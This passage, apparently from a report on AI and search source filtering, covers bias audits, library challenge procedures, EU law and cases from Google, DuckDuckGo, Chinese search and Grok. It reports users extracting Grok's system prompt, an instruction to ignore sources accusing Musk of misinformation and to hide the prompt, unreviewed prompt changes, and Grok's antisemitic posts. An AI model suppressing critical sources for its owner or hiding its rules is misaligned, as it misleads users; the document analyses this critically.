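To test for bias against particular outlets, the auditor can put the same article under two mastheads, one from each side, and compare how often the assistant cites each version. The two outlets need similar accuracy records. The test should use a closed copy of the search system, so that no reader sees a real newspaper's name on an article it never published.

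The auditor runs every pair with the filter off and then with it on. The first run is necessary because a model can prefer some outlets' names without any filter, as Khan and colleagues found when they attached different names to equivalent stories. The results might look like this:

| How often the assistant cites the article | Filter off | Filter on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a supporter's masthead | 60% | 57% | −3 points |
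| Under an opponent's masthead | 50% | 35% | −15 points |

Without the filter, the model favoured the supporter's masthead by 10 points, and the filter added another 12. Someone who saw only the results with the filter on would blame the filter for the whole 22-point gap. Removing the filter would correct only the 12 points it added and leave the model's own 10-point bias in place.

To test for bias against an opinion, an auditor can keep the source's record the same and reverse the opinion. For example, the auditor could write two reports about an invented city, with the same data quality, length and tone. One finds that rent control reduced the housing supply by 10%, and the other finds that rent control increased it by 10%. A tenants' union publishes one report, and a landlords' association with an equally good record publishes the other. Swapping the reports between the groups then shows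 whether the filter is reacting to the finding or to the group.

Because the city is invented, the assistant can't check the claim against what it knows about a real one, but it can still draw on general knowledge. If the model has learned that most economists expect rent control to reduce supply, it may treat the opposite finding as less likely, and that isn't necessarily unfair. That reasoning doesn't justify a filter that blocks the report before the model reads it.

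The same method can expose a hidden proxy for an opinion. If a company excludes pages that contain "housing justice", the auditor can take one page, replace the phrase with "housing policy" and run both versions through the filter. If only the edited version appears in the results, the phrase caused the exclusion, rather than the page's accuracy.

Outsiders can now run some of these tests without a company's help. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes TRACE, free software that runs a model inside a system the researcher controls. Researchers can fix the search results in advance, so any difference in citations must come from what happens after the search. They can change the system prompt, the tools or the stored memories about a user one at a time. They can also repeat each run to check for chance variation, since a model may cite different sources for the same question.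 TRACE can show how a model would respond to a company's published instruction, but it can't reproduce a secret blocklist inside ChatGPT.

Hagar tested how memories, the notes an assistant keeps about a user from earlier conversations, affect which sources it cites. Six models answered questions about the 2026 American midterm elections in 3,000 trials with fixed search results. When a memory said that the user preferred a publisher, that publisher appeared among the first three citations 33–39 percentage points more often. Memories that the user was a Republican or distrusted the mainstream media shifted citations toward the political right. The memory about distrust also increased citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 points.

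Minici and colleagues found no significant change when they described the user in 16 different ways, including as left- or right-wing. They used older models and live searches, whose results vary from one run to the next, and their descriptions didn't mention distrust of the media. Hagar used fixed results, which make a small effect easier to detect. An auditor who tests a new account with no history may therefore find no tilt, while a user with years of saved conversations gets a noticeably different set of sources.

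## Publishing the rule and hearing challenges

An auditor can check whether a company followed its rule only if the company has written the rule down. A blocked publisher also needs to see the rule to show that its website complies. Libraries handle this with a written selection policy and a procedure for challenging the staff's decisions.

### The parts of a written policy

According to the American Library Association's *Why Do I Need a Policy?*, every library should have a policy on how it chooses, discards and reconsiders items. The governing board should approve the policy and make sure that everyone concerned can read it. Most parts of such a policy have an equivalent for an AI assistant.

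| Part of the policy | In a library | For an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the collection is for and whom it serves | What the search is for, such as accurate answers about medicines |
| Who decides | Professional staff, under a policy the board has approved | A named team, under a policy the company has published |
| Criteria | Accuracy, currency, relevance, cost | The defects that justify each remedy, from a label to a full block |
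| Controversial topics | All sides, as far as space and budget allow | The same standard for sources on every side |
| Periodic review | A regular schedule | A regular schedule, and a new test whenever the model changes |
| Reconsideration | A way to object to an item | A way to object to a source, and a way to object to a block |

A library's board is responsible for the collection but often delegates the work. Readers and teachers may suggest books, but the American Library Association's *Responsibility for Selection* advises leaving the final decision to the professional staff. An AI company could likewise leave decisions about sources to a team that doesn't sell advertising, negotiate licences or deal with governments. People who do those jobs could still send the team evidence. Each entry on a blocklist should also record whether the AI company, an operator or a court imposed the block,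 so that a publisher knows where to complain.

The American Library Association's *Policies on Selecting Materials on Controversial Topics* offers a sample rule for disputed subjects. Under that rule, an author's politics, religion or nationality does not "automatically" decide whether the library includes an item, and neither does a local group's disapproval. The word "automatically" still lets staff count an author's politics as one reason among several. An AI company could prevent this by ruling out a source's politics as a reason altogether.

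Libraries should review their policies regularly, but the American Library Association's *Policy Revision* warns against changing a policy while a formal challenge is open. Otherwise a library could rewrite its rule to win the case. A checklist from the Illinois Library Association calls for a review every two years, which is too slow for an AI company because it replaces its models more often. A faulty rule also keeps doing damage while a company waits to change it. The company can decide the open challenge under the old rule, correct the rule immediately afterwards, and then recheck every site the old rule excluded.

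### What AI companies publish

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources and, on disputed topics, to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. OpenAI listed omitting certain viewpoints as one way a model could improperly steer a user. In ChatGPT, models also had to stop outside developers' customisation from introducing omissions that could keep users from forming informed opinions.

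These principles would rule out an obviously partisan blocklist, but they don't define a reliable source. A publisher couldn't use them to work out why its site had disappeared from ChatGPT's answers, or whom to ask about it.

They are also weaker in products that operators build. By default, an OpenAI model shouldn't withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, but an operator can override this with an explicit instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer wants to hide that its chatbot runs on GPT-4, and the approved reply is for the chatbot to say it isn't sure. If an operator marked its blocklist as confidential, the model would be expected to refuse to answer or leave the list out. If the operator hadn't asked for secrecy, the model shouldn't lie about the list.

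In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of them is honesty and transparency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and where it is uncertain. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found that the order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users was fundamentally unchanged and the "red line" principles were the same.

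Under one of those principles, people who use OpenAI's own products should be able to see the important rules behind a model's behaviour and the reasons for them. A blocklist that removed many of one side's sources would surely be an important rule, so the principle supports disclosing it in ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages operators to follow it too but doesn't require them to.

Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should be sceptical of low-quality or unreliable websites and give balanced information on contested questions. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, even when it can't explain why, so that they can look elsewhere. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI specifies how its model should recognise an unreliable website.

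xAI publishes the actual system prompts it gives to Grok. In July 2025 it told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported the complaints that followed. The Decoder found that the prompt for Grok 4 also asked for sources representing "all parties and stakeholders" on contentious topics. Users can spot a bad instruction in a public prompt, as they did in February 2025 when they found one telling Grok to ignore certain sources, according to Fortune (2025).

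One of xAI's later changes used a broad exclusion to fix a narrow problem. To stop Grok from giving its surname as Hitler, xAI told it that outside sources "cannot be trusted" on its identity, behaviour or preferences, and that it should avoid searching the web on those subjects. The software developer Simon Willison published the wording. The instruction would prevent Grok from repeating an online joke, but it could also exclude a newspaper's investigation into Grok's mistakes. A rule limited to questions about Grok's name would have dealt with the joke.

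Even a complete prompt doesn't explain everything a model does. The Decoder reported that Grok 4 searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering questions about immigration and abortion, although its prompt contained no instruction to do so. A company that wants to be open about its sources therefore has to publish test results as well as instructions.

### Will published rules help spammers?

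Companies have good reason to worry about publishing their rules, because a spammer who knows exactly how a filter works can alter a page until it passes.

Most of this risk comes from revealing how the company detects spam. The company can publish a criterion, such as "We exclude sites that invent their authors", and keep private the program it uses to look for AI-generated faces in authors' photographs. Spammers who learn about the program can switch to a different kind of photograph, but to comply with the criterion they have to stop inventing authors.

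Some criteria are easy to fake. If a company published a rule that every site must have a corrections page, spammers would add one and fill it with invented corrections. A criterion should describe the actual defect, such as leaving serious errors uncorrected, and a reviewer should check any corrections a site offers as evidence.

Google already does something similar, publishing its guidelines for human raters but not its ranking formula.

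Deciding whether to publish the list of blocked sites is harder. A full list would let outsiders check it for bias. The owner of a spam network could also use it to see which sites to replace, but could already find that out by asking the assistant about each one. A reasonable compromise would be to name the blocked news outlets, charities and campaign groups, and give only totals for ordinary spam.

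The owner of any blocked site should be able to see that it is blocked and why. Google offers something like this in Search Console, where verified owners can see penalties that Google's staff have imposed and ask for a review.

Keeping detection methods secret can also hide bias. A spam program that flags the phrase "housing justice" would suppress a viewpoint even if the published rule were neutral. To catch this, an independent auditor needs confidential access to the program, or at least permission to run paired tests on it.

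### What an answer should tell its reader

Every search leaves pages out, and a list of them all would make an answer unreadable. A notice is useful when an exclusion could have changed the answer:

- The user asked for the blocked source by name.
- The blocked page would otherwise have been among the pages the assistant read.
- The block left the assistant with too little evidence, or with evidence from only one side.

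The notice should identify the source, give the reason and explain how to see the page. For example, the assistant could write, "I left out one matching page because its site copies the name and design of a real newspaper. You can open the page or read the evidence." The reason should be a fact the reader can check, not a phrase such as "low quality".

The assistant should also tell users who decided to exclude a source. A ChatGPT user who asks for BBC reporting should learn that the BBC blocks ChatGPT's crawler, or they might think OpenAI distrusts the BBC. Someone using a pharmacy's chatbot should learn that the pharmacy limits the chatbot's searches to five medical sites.

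The model needs a record of removed pages to write these notices, because the search tool may remove a page before the model receives the results. The tool should record what it removed and why, and either pass that record to the model or show it directly to the user.

Readers also need a way to open excluded pages, as they do with library web filters. One draft in the American Library Association's *ALA Intellectual Freedom Committee Report to Council* (2025) recommends that libraries encourage users to ask for unfiltered access and respect their privacy when they do. An assistant could let readers open an excluded page without giving a reason, unless it contains malware or illegal material. It shouldn't store the request as a preference, because that could change the sources in later answers, as Hagar's experiments showed.

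If a company shows thousands of users a notice that wrongly says a publisher invents quotations, it damages the publisher's reputation as well as its traffic, and the company may be liable for defamation. The company therefore needs evidence before it shows such a reason, and a quick way to correct mistakes.

### How libraries hear a challenge

The American Library Association updated its procedure in November 2026. In the American Library Association's *Formal Reconsideration*, a challenge goes through these steps:

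1. Someone sends the library a written request that explains their concerns about an item.
2. The library promptly acknowledges the request and explains the steps and the timetable.
3. Staff note whether the person represents a group, whether they have examined the whole item, and what they want the library to do.
4. Staff prepare a file with a summary of the item, the selection criteria it meets, positive reviews, awards, the number of loans and the number of nearby libraries that own it.
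5. Reviewers examine the whole work and compare it with the selection policy.
6. The library decides whether to keep the item or take other action, and replies in writing without using an impersonal form letter.
7. If the policy allows an appeal, the library explains how to make one and by what date.
8. The library keeps a dated record and considers whether the procedure needs improving.

The American Library Association's *Sample Reconsideration or Statement of Concern Form* asks people what an item does well and what concerns them about it, and promises an answer within 30 days. Some libraries refer the request to a committee. The association's *Reconsideration Committees* recommends an odd number of members, to avoid ties, and a report that includes any minority opinion. The committee can recommend keeping the item where it is, moving it or removing it. The item stays available during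 the review.

Much of this would suit an AI company. Just as a committee can move a book instead of removing it, the company could label a source or require a second one instead of excluding it. A reviewer who has to write out a decision must connect the evidence to a published criterion, and recording minority opinions would help an auditor find the closest decisions.

A reviewer can read a whole novel but not a whole website with 20,000 pages. For a site that large, the reviewer could read the pages named in the complaint and a random sample of the rest. If the complaint concerns three false articles and none of 50 randomly chosen articles has a serious error, it makes more sense to deal with those three articles than to block the site.

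An AI company shouldn't copy the procedure's preference for one outcome. The file lists positive reviews and awards, but the procedure doesn't require negative reviews. The association also suggests that, after the decision, staff ask whether they preserved access to the item and gained allies. This preference is understandable for an organisation that defends libraries against censorship, and the complaint already gives the case against the book. But a reader with a sound complaint about a medical guide might feel that the library had decided in advance. A company should judge its procedure by how many wrong decisions it corrects, including both decisions to use a source and decisions to block one.

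### Sources that the assistant never reads

The reconsideration procedure mainly protects books that a library already owns. A challenged book stays on the shelf during the review, so the complainant has to wait. If an AI company also left everything unchanged during a review, the blocked publisher would have to wait instead, and a wrongly blocked site could lose a month of readers before anyone replied.

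Libraries have some procedures for items missing from their collections. In its sample policy on controversial topics, the American Library Association acknowledges that a library may omit things some readers consider important, and lets those readers ask for reconsideration too. The Illinois checklist includes a separate procedure for requesting additions.

An AI company could restore a challenged site while it reviews the challenge if a quick check finds no malware or impersonation. The company should do this only when using the site in the meantime poses little danger, so a site selling an untested cancer cure would stay blocked. Until the review ends, the assistant would name the restored site when using it as a source and look for a second source.

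### Mass challenges

Some people take lists of titles from the internet and challenge them all, as happened in several American library disputes. The association suggests that libraries define who may complain, accept only one item per form, reject incomplete forms and limit how often each person can file a challenge, for example to once a month or three times a year. A library can also set how long its decision stands, which is three years in the sample form.

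An AI company would face similar abuse on a larger scale, because a campaign could use AI to write thousands of different complaints about one newspaper. The company should judge the evidence and ignore how many people send it, so 5,000 reports of the same false quotation would count as one error to check.

Some library limits would work badly for an assistant. Under a limit of three challenges a year, NPR would have had to spread its reports of the 37 linked websites over 13 years. The company should accept one report about a whole network if the evidence of common ownership covers every site in it. A three-year freeze would keep a hacked site blocked long after its owner had repaired it, so new evidence should reopen a case at any time.

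When a publisher challenges a block, the company can ask it to prove that it controls the site, as Search Console does. The company should also ask for specific pages and evidence, but not for anything that requires a lawyer. The workload could be manageable. If 10,000 publishers appealed in a year and each appeal took two hours, the company would need about 11 full-time reviewers.

### What European law requires

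European Union law gives some website owners rights against search engines. Regulation 2019/1150, which took effect in July 2020, requires search engines to publish the main factors in their rankings and the relative importance of each. If a search engine removes or demotes a site after a complaint from a third party, it must let the site's owner read the complaint. Search engines don't have to reveal their algorithms, or information that would help people deceive consumers by manipulating the results. An AI company could similarly publish its criteria for excluding sources while keeping its detection methods private.

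The regulation has large gaps. It covers businesses that offer goods or services to consumers, so a charity with a free information site might have no rights under it. The right to read a complaint is useless if the search engine acted without one. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation because newer laws overlap with it, so a publisher should check that a duty is still in force before relying on it.

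An AI assistant might count as a search engine under this regulation. The legal definition covers services that let people search, in principle, all websites on any subject, and it allows results in any format. An assistant that searches the open web seems to fit this definition, but one that an operator has limited to five medical sites does not.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives stronger complaint rights, but mainly to people who post on online platforms such as social networks. A platform must explain why it removed or restricted a post, and the user then has at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform can't leave the decision on that complaint entirely to software, and the user can take the dispute to an independent body. These rights don't extend to websites that a search engine has dropped. A charity probably can't use them against an AI assistant either, because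 an assistant that fetches the charity's web page isn't storing and publishing it at the charity's request.

Search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU can face additional duties, including assessing risks to freedom of expression and media pluralism. OpenAI reported about 120 million such users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025. A risk assessment might reveal a biased filter, but it wouldn't give a publisher a decision on its own case.

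| Procedure | Who can use it | When it applies | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library reconsideration | Residents, students or staff, depending on the library | After the library has chosen an item | A review and a written decision |
| Regulation 2019/1150 | Businesses with websites | After a third party's complaint affects the site's ranking | A chance to read the complaint |
| Digital Services Act complaints | Users of online platforms | After the platform restricts their content | Reasons, a review and an outside dispute body |
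| NewsGuard's review | Publishers that may fail a criterion | Before NewsGuard publishes the rating | A chance to comment |

NewsGuard's practice of contacting a publisher first catches some mistakes before they do damage. An AI company could do the same before blocking an established publisher for inaccuracy. It couldn't contact every spam site, and warning a scammer would give them more time to find victims. In those cases the company has to block first and offer a quick review afterwards.

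### One challenge from start to finish

Suppose a small charity runs a website with 140 pages of advice for people with a rare kidney disease. It rents cheap web space on a server that hosts 400 websites, 312 of which are spam sites selling fake supplements. On 2 March an AI company's spam filter blocks the whole server.

A week later, a volunteer asks the assistant what the charity recommends about diet. The assistant replies that it can't use the charity's website because an automatic filter has classified the site as part of a spam network, and links to the page for challenges. Without the notice, the volunteer might have assumed that the assistant preferred other sources.

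On 10 March the charity proves that it controls the site and asks the company to lift the block, disputing the claim that it belongs to a spam network. As evidence, it gives its charity registration, the names of its medical advisers and a letter from the hosting company confirming that the other sites have different owners. A charity with two employees can gather this evidence in an afternoon.

The company acknowledges the request the next day and promises a decision by 24 March. A quick scan finds no malware or hidden instructions, so the assistant may use the site in the meantime if it names the charity and finds a second source for any medical claim.

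The company's published criterion excludes sites that post deceptive or mass-produced filler, and any other sites belonging to the same operator. A reviewer who didn't design the filter finds no common ownership, copied text or links between the charity and the supplement sellers. They share only a server, which is a reason to look more closely but doesn't meet the criterion.

The reviewer then reads the charity's ten most visited pages and 20 others chosen at random, and checks that spammers haven't hacked part of the site. One page gives a drug dose from a guideline that doctors replaced two years ago. This is a defect, but it has nothing to do with spam. If the company used it to justify keeping the whole block, it would be changing its reason in the middle of the challenge, and the charity would lose because of a page nobody had mentioned, after it had answered the accusation of spam.

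On 24 March the company lifts the block and explains why in writing. It separately excludes the outdated page from questions about doses until the charity corrects it, and tells the charity which figure is wrong. The charity can appeal the exclusion to a different reviewer within 30 days. Instead, it updates the page the same afternoon, and the company restores the page after checking the new dose.

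The company still has to correct the cause. Of the 400 sites the filter blocked, 88 (22%) weren't spam. The company should restore the other 87 without waiting for their owners to complain, and look for the same mistake on other shared servers. It should also test whether the filter favours one side of any dispute, because small campaign groups may use cheap hosting more often than the trade associations they oppose.

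## Cases from search engines and AI assistants

Real disputes seldom leave a record as clear as the kidney charity's. In 2017 a small socialist news site accused Google of censorship, based mainly on a fall in visitors.

### Google and the World Socialist Web Site

On 25 April 2017 Google announced changes to its search engine to deal with fake news. It estimated that about 0.25% of daily queries had been returning offensive or clearly misleading content, and gave the example of Holocaust-denial pages that had turned up the previous December. It had given its human raters more examples of bad pages, including hoaxes and "unsupported conspiracy theories". It had also adjusted its ranking to favour "authoritative" pages and to demote low-quality ones rather than remove them from the index.

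The World Socialist Web Site, a Trotskyist publication, soon noticed it was losing readers. Damon and Niemuth (2017) published the site's own figures in July in *New Google algorithm restricts access to left-wing, progressive web sites*. Damon and North (2017) added estimates from SEMrush, which sells web traffic data, in *Google’s New Search Protocol Is Restricting Access*. Wakabayashi (2017), reporting for the New York Times in September, used data from another company, SimilarWeb, and found a smaller loss.

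| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Visits from Google (the site's figures) | April to July, with July estimated | −72% |
| Daily appearances in Google results (Google's webmaster tool) | Three months to late July | −70% |
| Average position in Google results (same tool) | Three months to late July | From 15.9 to 37.2 |
| Traffic from Google (SEMrush estimate) | About three months | −67% |
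| Traffic from all search engines (SimilarWeb) | May–July against the three months before | −34% |
| Traffic from everywhere else (SimilarWeb) | May–July against the three months before | +1% |

All the sources agree that the site lost a lot of search traffic. Its search traffic had peaked in April, so comparing only April with July makes the loss look larger than comparing longer periods does. Traffic from elsewhere held steady, which suggests that readers hadn't simply lost interest. The site's average position fell roughly from the second page of results to the fourth, which points to a change in ranking but isn't conclusive, because the average also depends on which searches people make.

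The site's writers Damon and North claimed much more than these figures show. They asserted that Google's raters had flagged and "blackballed" the site and 12 others, and that Google was probably also filtering out words associated with socialism. They had no documents or witnesses from inside Google, which says its raters don't decide where pages rank. Sheffield (2017), in *'Fake news' or free speech*, quotes Damon's argument that the "universality" of the losses showed they were deliberate. But a new formula applied to every website would also cause losses at many sites at once.

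The SEMrush list can't show that Google singled out the left, because the writers described all 13 sites on it as socialist, progressive or anti-war. Nobody had looked up comparable conservative sites or small nonpolitical sites. The losses also fit the theory badly. The liberal Media Matters, which has little connection to Trotskyism, lost 42%, twice as much as the anti-war site CounterPunch. Wakabayashi couldn't find equally large declines at every publication the World Socialist Web Site had named.

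The timing is uncertain too. Common Dreams, another site on the list, dated its losses to late May, a month after Google's announcement. Google had made 1,600 changes to its search engine the year before, more than four a day, so a change unrelated to fake news could have caused some of the losses. The World Socialist Web Site (2017) complained in its open letter to Google that searches now led to milder left-wing sites such as the socialist magazine Jacobin. If so, Google could have been favouring more moderate socialism, but it wasn't suppressing socialism in general.

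Google's stated rule doesn't mention any opinion, and Google had a good reason to act on Holocaust denial. But "authoritative" is nearly as vague as "suitable", the word Marjorie Fiske's librarians used. If a formula measures authority by a site's standing among established publishers, it will tend to demote sites that exist to attack those publishers, even accurate ones. Authority would then be a proxy for opinion, even if nobody at Google intended it.

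The site had no way to find out. Google's new feedback buttons covered search suggestions and the answers highlighted above the results, but not ranking. North told Wakabayashi that Google never replied to him, and Google declined to discuss the site with the newspaper. Pandu Nayak, who worked on search quality at Google, argued that the algorithm's purpose mattered more than the algorithm itself. That is a fair reason to publish guidelines, but knowing the purpose doesn't explain why 145 of a publisher's 150 best search terms no longer lead to its site. A year later, the World Socialist Web Site's *New York Times covers up Google’s censorship* (2018) still called this censorship and accused the newspaper of hiding it.

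The site's loss of search traffic is well documented, but the political motive is the site's inference. Google could have settled whether the motive was political by running the old and new rankings on the same searches and comparing how sites with similar records of accuracy ranked.

### The European ban on RT and Sputnik

The EU had the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik removed from European search results, and its role is publicly documented. On 2 March 2022, six days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, EU sanctions made it illegal to broadcast the outlets or to help anyone else do so. In the law, Council Regulation 2022/350, the EU accuses them of spreading propaganda under the control of the Russian leadership. The regulation mentions cable, satellite, internet providers and video platforms, but not search engines. The European Commission extended the ban to search in a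 letter to Google, which became public through Lumen, an archive of takedown requests. The Commission reasoned that a search engine helps people reach a page by listing it, so Google had to keep the outlets' links and text out of results in the EU.

In July 2022 the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the ban by RT's French branch. The court accepted that the ban restricted freedom of expression but found it justified, partly because it was temporary and the outlet had supported the invasion on air. The judges also thought a milder remedy, such as a warning banner, would have been less effective.

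The EU handled the procedure far better than Google had in 2017, because it named the outlets, published its reasons and had to defend them in court. But the ban isn't viewpoint-neutral. One reason for it was that the outlets justified the war, so an equally inaccurate broadcaster that condemned the invasion would have stayed on air.

Supporters of the ban can reply that RT is an arm of a government that was waging a war of aggression. A rule against the state broadcasters of any such government would apply regardless of the opinions they broadcast. It would still be too broad for search, because RT's pages are evidence of how Russia explained the invasion to foreign audiences.

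It also hasn't kept Russian state media out of AI assistants. In October 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think tank, reported that four chatbots had cited Russian state-attributed sources, including outlets under EU sanctions, in about 18% of their answers to questions about the war.

### DuckDuckGo's voluntary down-ranking

DuckDuckGo, a search engine known for protecting its users' privacy, acted in the same month without being ordered to. Its founder, Gabriel Weinberg, announced on Twitter that it was down-ranking "sites associated with Russian disinformation". Many users were angry, and some said they would leave. They had chosen DuckDuckGo as an alternative to Google and thought it was now doing what they disliked about Google. Weinberg replied that search engines rank more relevant pages above less relevant ones, and that doing so isn't censorship.

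Weinberg was right that every search engine has to rank pages, but users mainly wanted to know how his chose the sites to demote. "Associated with" could cover a fake newspaper run from Moscow to deceive readers, but also an American blogger who sincerely agrees with the Kremlin. Weinberg didn't name the sites or explain how far they would fall in the rankings, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the rule applied to bloggers like this.

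DuckDuckGo's remedy was milder than the EU's, because users could still look for a site by name. DuckDuckGo also told people about the policy, whereas Google had described its own only in general terms and many companies never disclose theirs. The announcement drew complaints, and a company that watched the reaction might conclude that silence is safer. DuckDuckGo's later help page on news rankings gives narrower grounds for moving a site down, such as misleading readers about who owns it. If Weinberg had announced that rule in March, users would have had something specific to check.

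### Political filtering for China

Search engines in China exclude political material as a condition of operating there. In *Missing Links* (2023), Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, tested eight Chinese services with search functions, including Baidu and Microsoft's Bing. It found more than 60,000 rules that removed some or all results. Baidu had more rules than Bing, but Bing's political rules were broader and affected more searches.

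This evidence is much stronger than a loss of traffic because the researchers worked out which words or combinations of words triggered each restriction, so they could distinguish filtering from poor ranking. Many of the words concern Chinese politics, and an equally accurate page that praised the Communist Party would not be restricted in the same way. The rules therefore fail the test of equal treatment, and they seem impossible to describe in neutral terms.

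Some of the rules block all results, while others work as allowlists, which permit results only from approved sites. An allowlist for medicine can still be quality control if any site with sound evidence could qualify. But a site that documents the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre can't qualify for a Chinese allowlist by being accurate.

Chinese law holds search companies responsible for what users find, but the companies' rules differ, so they seem to choose many of the details themselves. Baidu sometimes tells users that it has left out results because of laws and policies, but it doesn't identify the missing pages, and users have no realistic way to appeal.

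Microsoft can rightly argue that it must obey Chinese law or leave China. It can also argue that a censored Bing gives people more than they would have without it, but this is harder to defend when Bing's political rules affected more searches than those of its main Chinese competitor.

A filter built for one country can also affect users elsewhere. In 2022 Citizen Lab found that Bing was withholding search suggestions for politically sensitive Chinese names in the United States and Canada. Microsoft attributed this to a technical error and said it had fixed it. The writers in *Zhang v. Baidu* had alleged something similar about results in the United States, but no court tested the allegation. An AI company that buys search results from another company could inherit such a filter without noticing.

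### The right to be forgotten

European privacy law can also require search engines to remove accurate pages from their results, but to protect privacy rather than because of anyone's opinions. In 1998 a Spanish newspaper printed notices of a property auction connected with Mario Costeja González's debts. Years later, a Google search for his name still led to them. In May 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can ask a search engine to remove such links if the information is inadequate, irrelevant, excessive or out of date. The search engine may refuse if the public has a strong interest in finding the page, for example because the person is a politician.

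The exclusion applies only to searches for the person's name, so someone researching Spanish property auctions could still find the notice. The newspaper didn't have to delete it. In 2019 the court added that EU law doesn't require Google to remove the links worldwide. Google has removed roughly half of the pages that people asked it to consider, according to its transparency report.

The rule does well on all four tests. It does not single out any opinion, it applies equally to left-wing and right-wing newspapers, it is in place before each request, and it requires someone to look at the page. But a dishonest businessman could still use it to hide an old fraud, and Google has to judge the public interest with little help from the newspaper, which may not know about the request.

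Disclosure is unusually difficult here because telling users that a particular person had requested a removal would draw attention to what the person wanted forgotten. Google therefore puts a general notice under results for many names, whether or not it has removed anything. In 2020 Sweden's data protection authority fined Google partly for telling website owners which links it had removed and who had asked, because the owners could republish the page at a new address. A company that excludes a source for inaccuracy has no such privacy reason not to tell the publisher.

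### Grok and its owner's reputation

xAI gave Grok a much cruder rule in February 2025. Soon after the release of Grok 3, a user on X posting as Wyatt Walls shared screenshots of its system prompt. According to VentureBeat, one line told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Musk owned the company and was then working for Trump's administration. Grok had been naming him as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X.

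xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the instruction, so its existence isn't in doubt. The rest of the story depends on his account. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes him as saying that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, that xAI reversed it as soon as users pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved. A former xAI engineer asked in public whether people could really change Grok's prompt without review. If they could, xAI lacked a basic safeguard, whoever wrote the line.

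Babuschkin also presented the episode as proof that open prompts work. Users found the rule in February by getting Grok to reveal it. xAI began publishing its prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, only after another unauthorised change in May, according to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) pointed out that the prompt included an instruction never to display its text. Babuschkin said this was only meant to keep the text from slipping into answers.

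The instruction fails all four tests. It names the opinion it excludes, and it doesn't apply to sources that accuse other people. Someone added it while Grok was embarrassing its owner, and it applies regardless of a source's evidence. Read literally, it would exclude an article that mentioned the accusation against Musk to refute it.

xAI did have a real problem to solve. Nobody has an agreed way to measure who spreads the most misinformation, and many web pages on the subject repeat one another. The company could have told Grok to explain this and to demand evidence before ranking anybody. By April Grok was giving that sort of answer. It told The Decoder that identifying the biggest spreader was difficult and the evidence inconclusive. The Decoder suspected a deliberate change because the new answer was so consistent, which is plausible, though new search results could also have contributed.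 The cautious answer would be fair as long as Grok was equally cautious about Musk's critics.

### Grok and the media

On 6 July 2025, xAI added an instruction for Grok to look for sources "representing all parties" when a question involved current events, statistics or subjective claims, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. The instruction continued, "No need to repeat this to the user." It did not exclude any sources. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that a version from about two months earlier had only warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media.

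Part of the instruction was good advice. A newspaper column about rent control is an opinion, and an assistant shouldn't present it as a fact. The instruction also named no party and told Grok to use more sources, not fewer. But it told Grok to presume bias only in the media. A think tank's report or a politician's post on X can be just as subjective, and Grok had no instruction to distrust those. One user complained that Grok had cited the conservative Heritage Foundation in an answer that called electing more Democrats "detrimental". A single answer can't show that the instruction was responsible, but the Heritage Foundation is the kind of source the instruction didn't cover.

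The rule's history also gives grounds for suspicion. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States was more common than left-wing violence. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised changes. If xAI thought the claim was wrong, it could have checked the studies behind it. The rule against trusting the media instead reduced the influence of everyone who reported such findings. No public document shows who asked for the rule, so it is an inference that Musk ordered it for this purpose.

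The New York Times tested Grok's prompts from different dates on 41 political questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy, though Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A version for businesses that ran without xAI's editorial instructions gave more neutral answers, which is good evidence that the prompts caused the shift. But the newspaper tested whole prompts, which also told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, and it measured answers rather than citations. Its results therefore can't separate the effect of the instruction to distrust the media from that of the other instructions.

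xAI kept changing the rules that month:

- On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI took it offline for a time and apologised.
- On 11 July it told Grok not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media".
- The prompts that followed the apology told Grok to assume bias both in the media and on X, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok’s horrific behavior*. This treated the two more equally.
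- On 15 July xAI told Grok to rely on its own analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk or the company, as Willison (2025) recorded. This was meant to stop Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions, which, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk’s views* noted, did not occur when someone asked for the best type of mango.

Users could see the instruction about the media within hours, but xAI's published prompts were incomplete. Willison found that one of the sentences blamed for the antisemitic posts was missing from the published history.

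### Election questions in 2026

The next dispute about Grok was about its searches. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch report on a test by Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh. Convovo asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American races and told them not to hedge. Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%.

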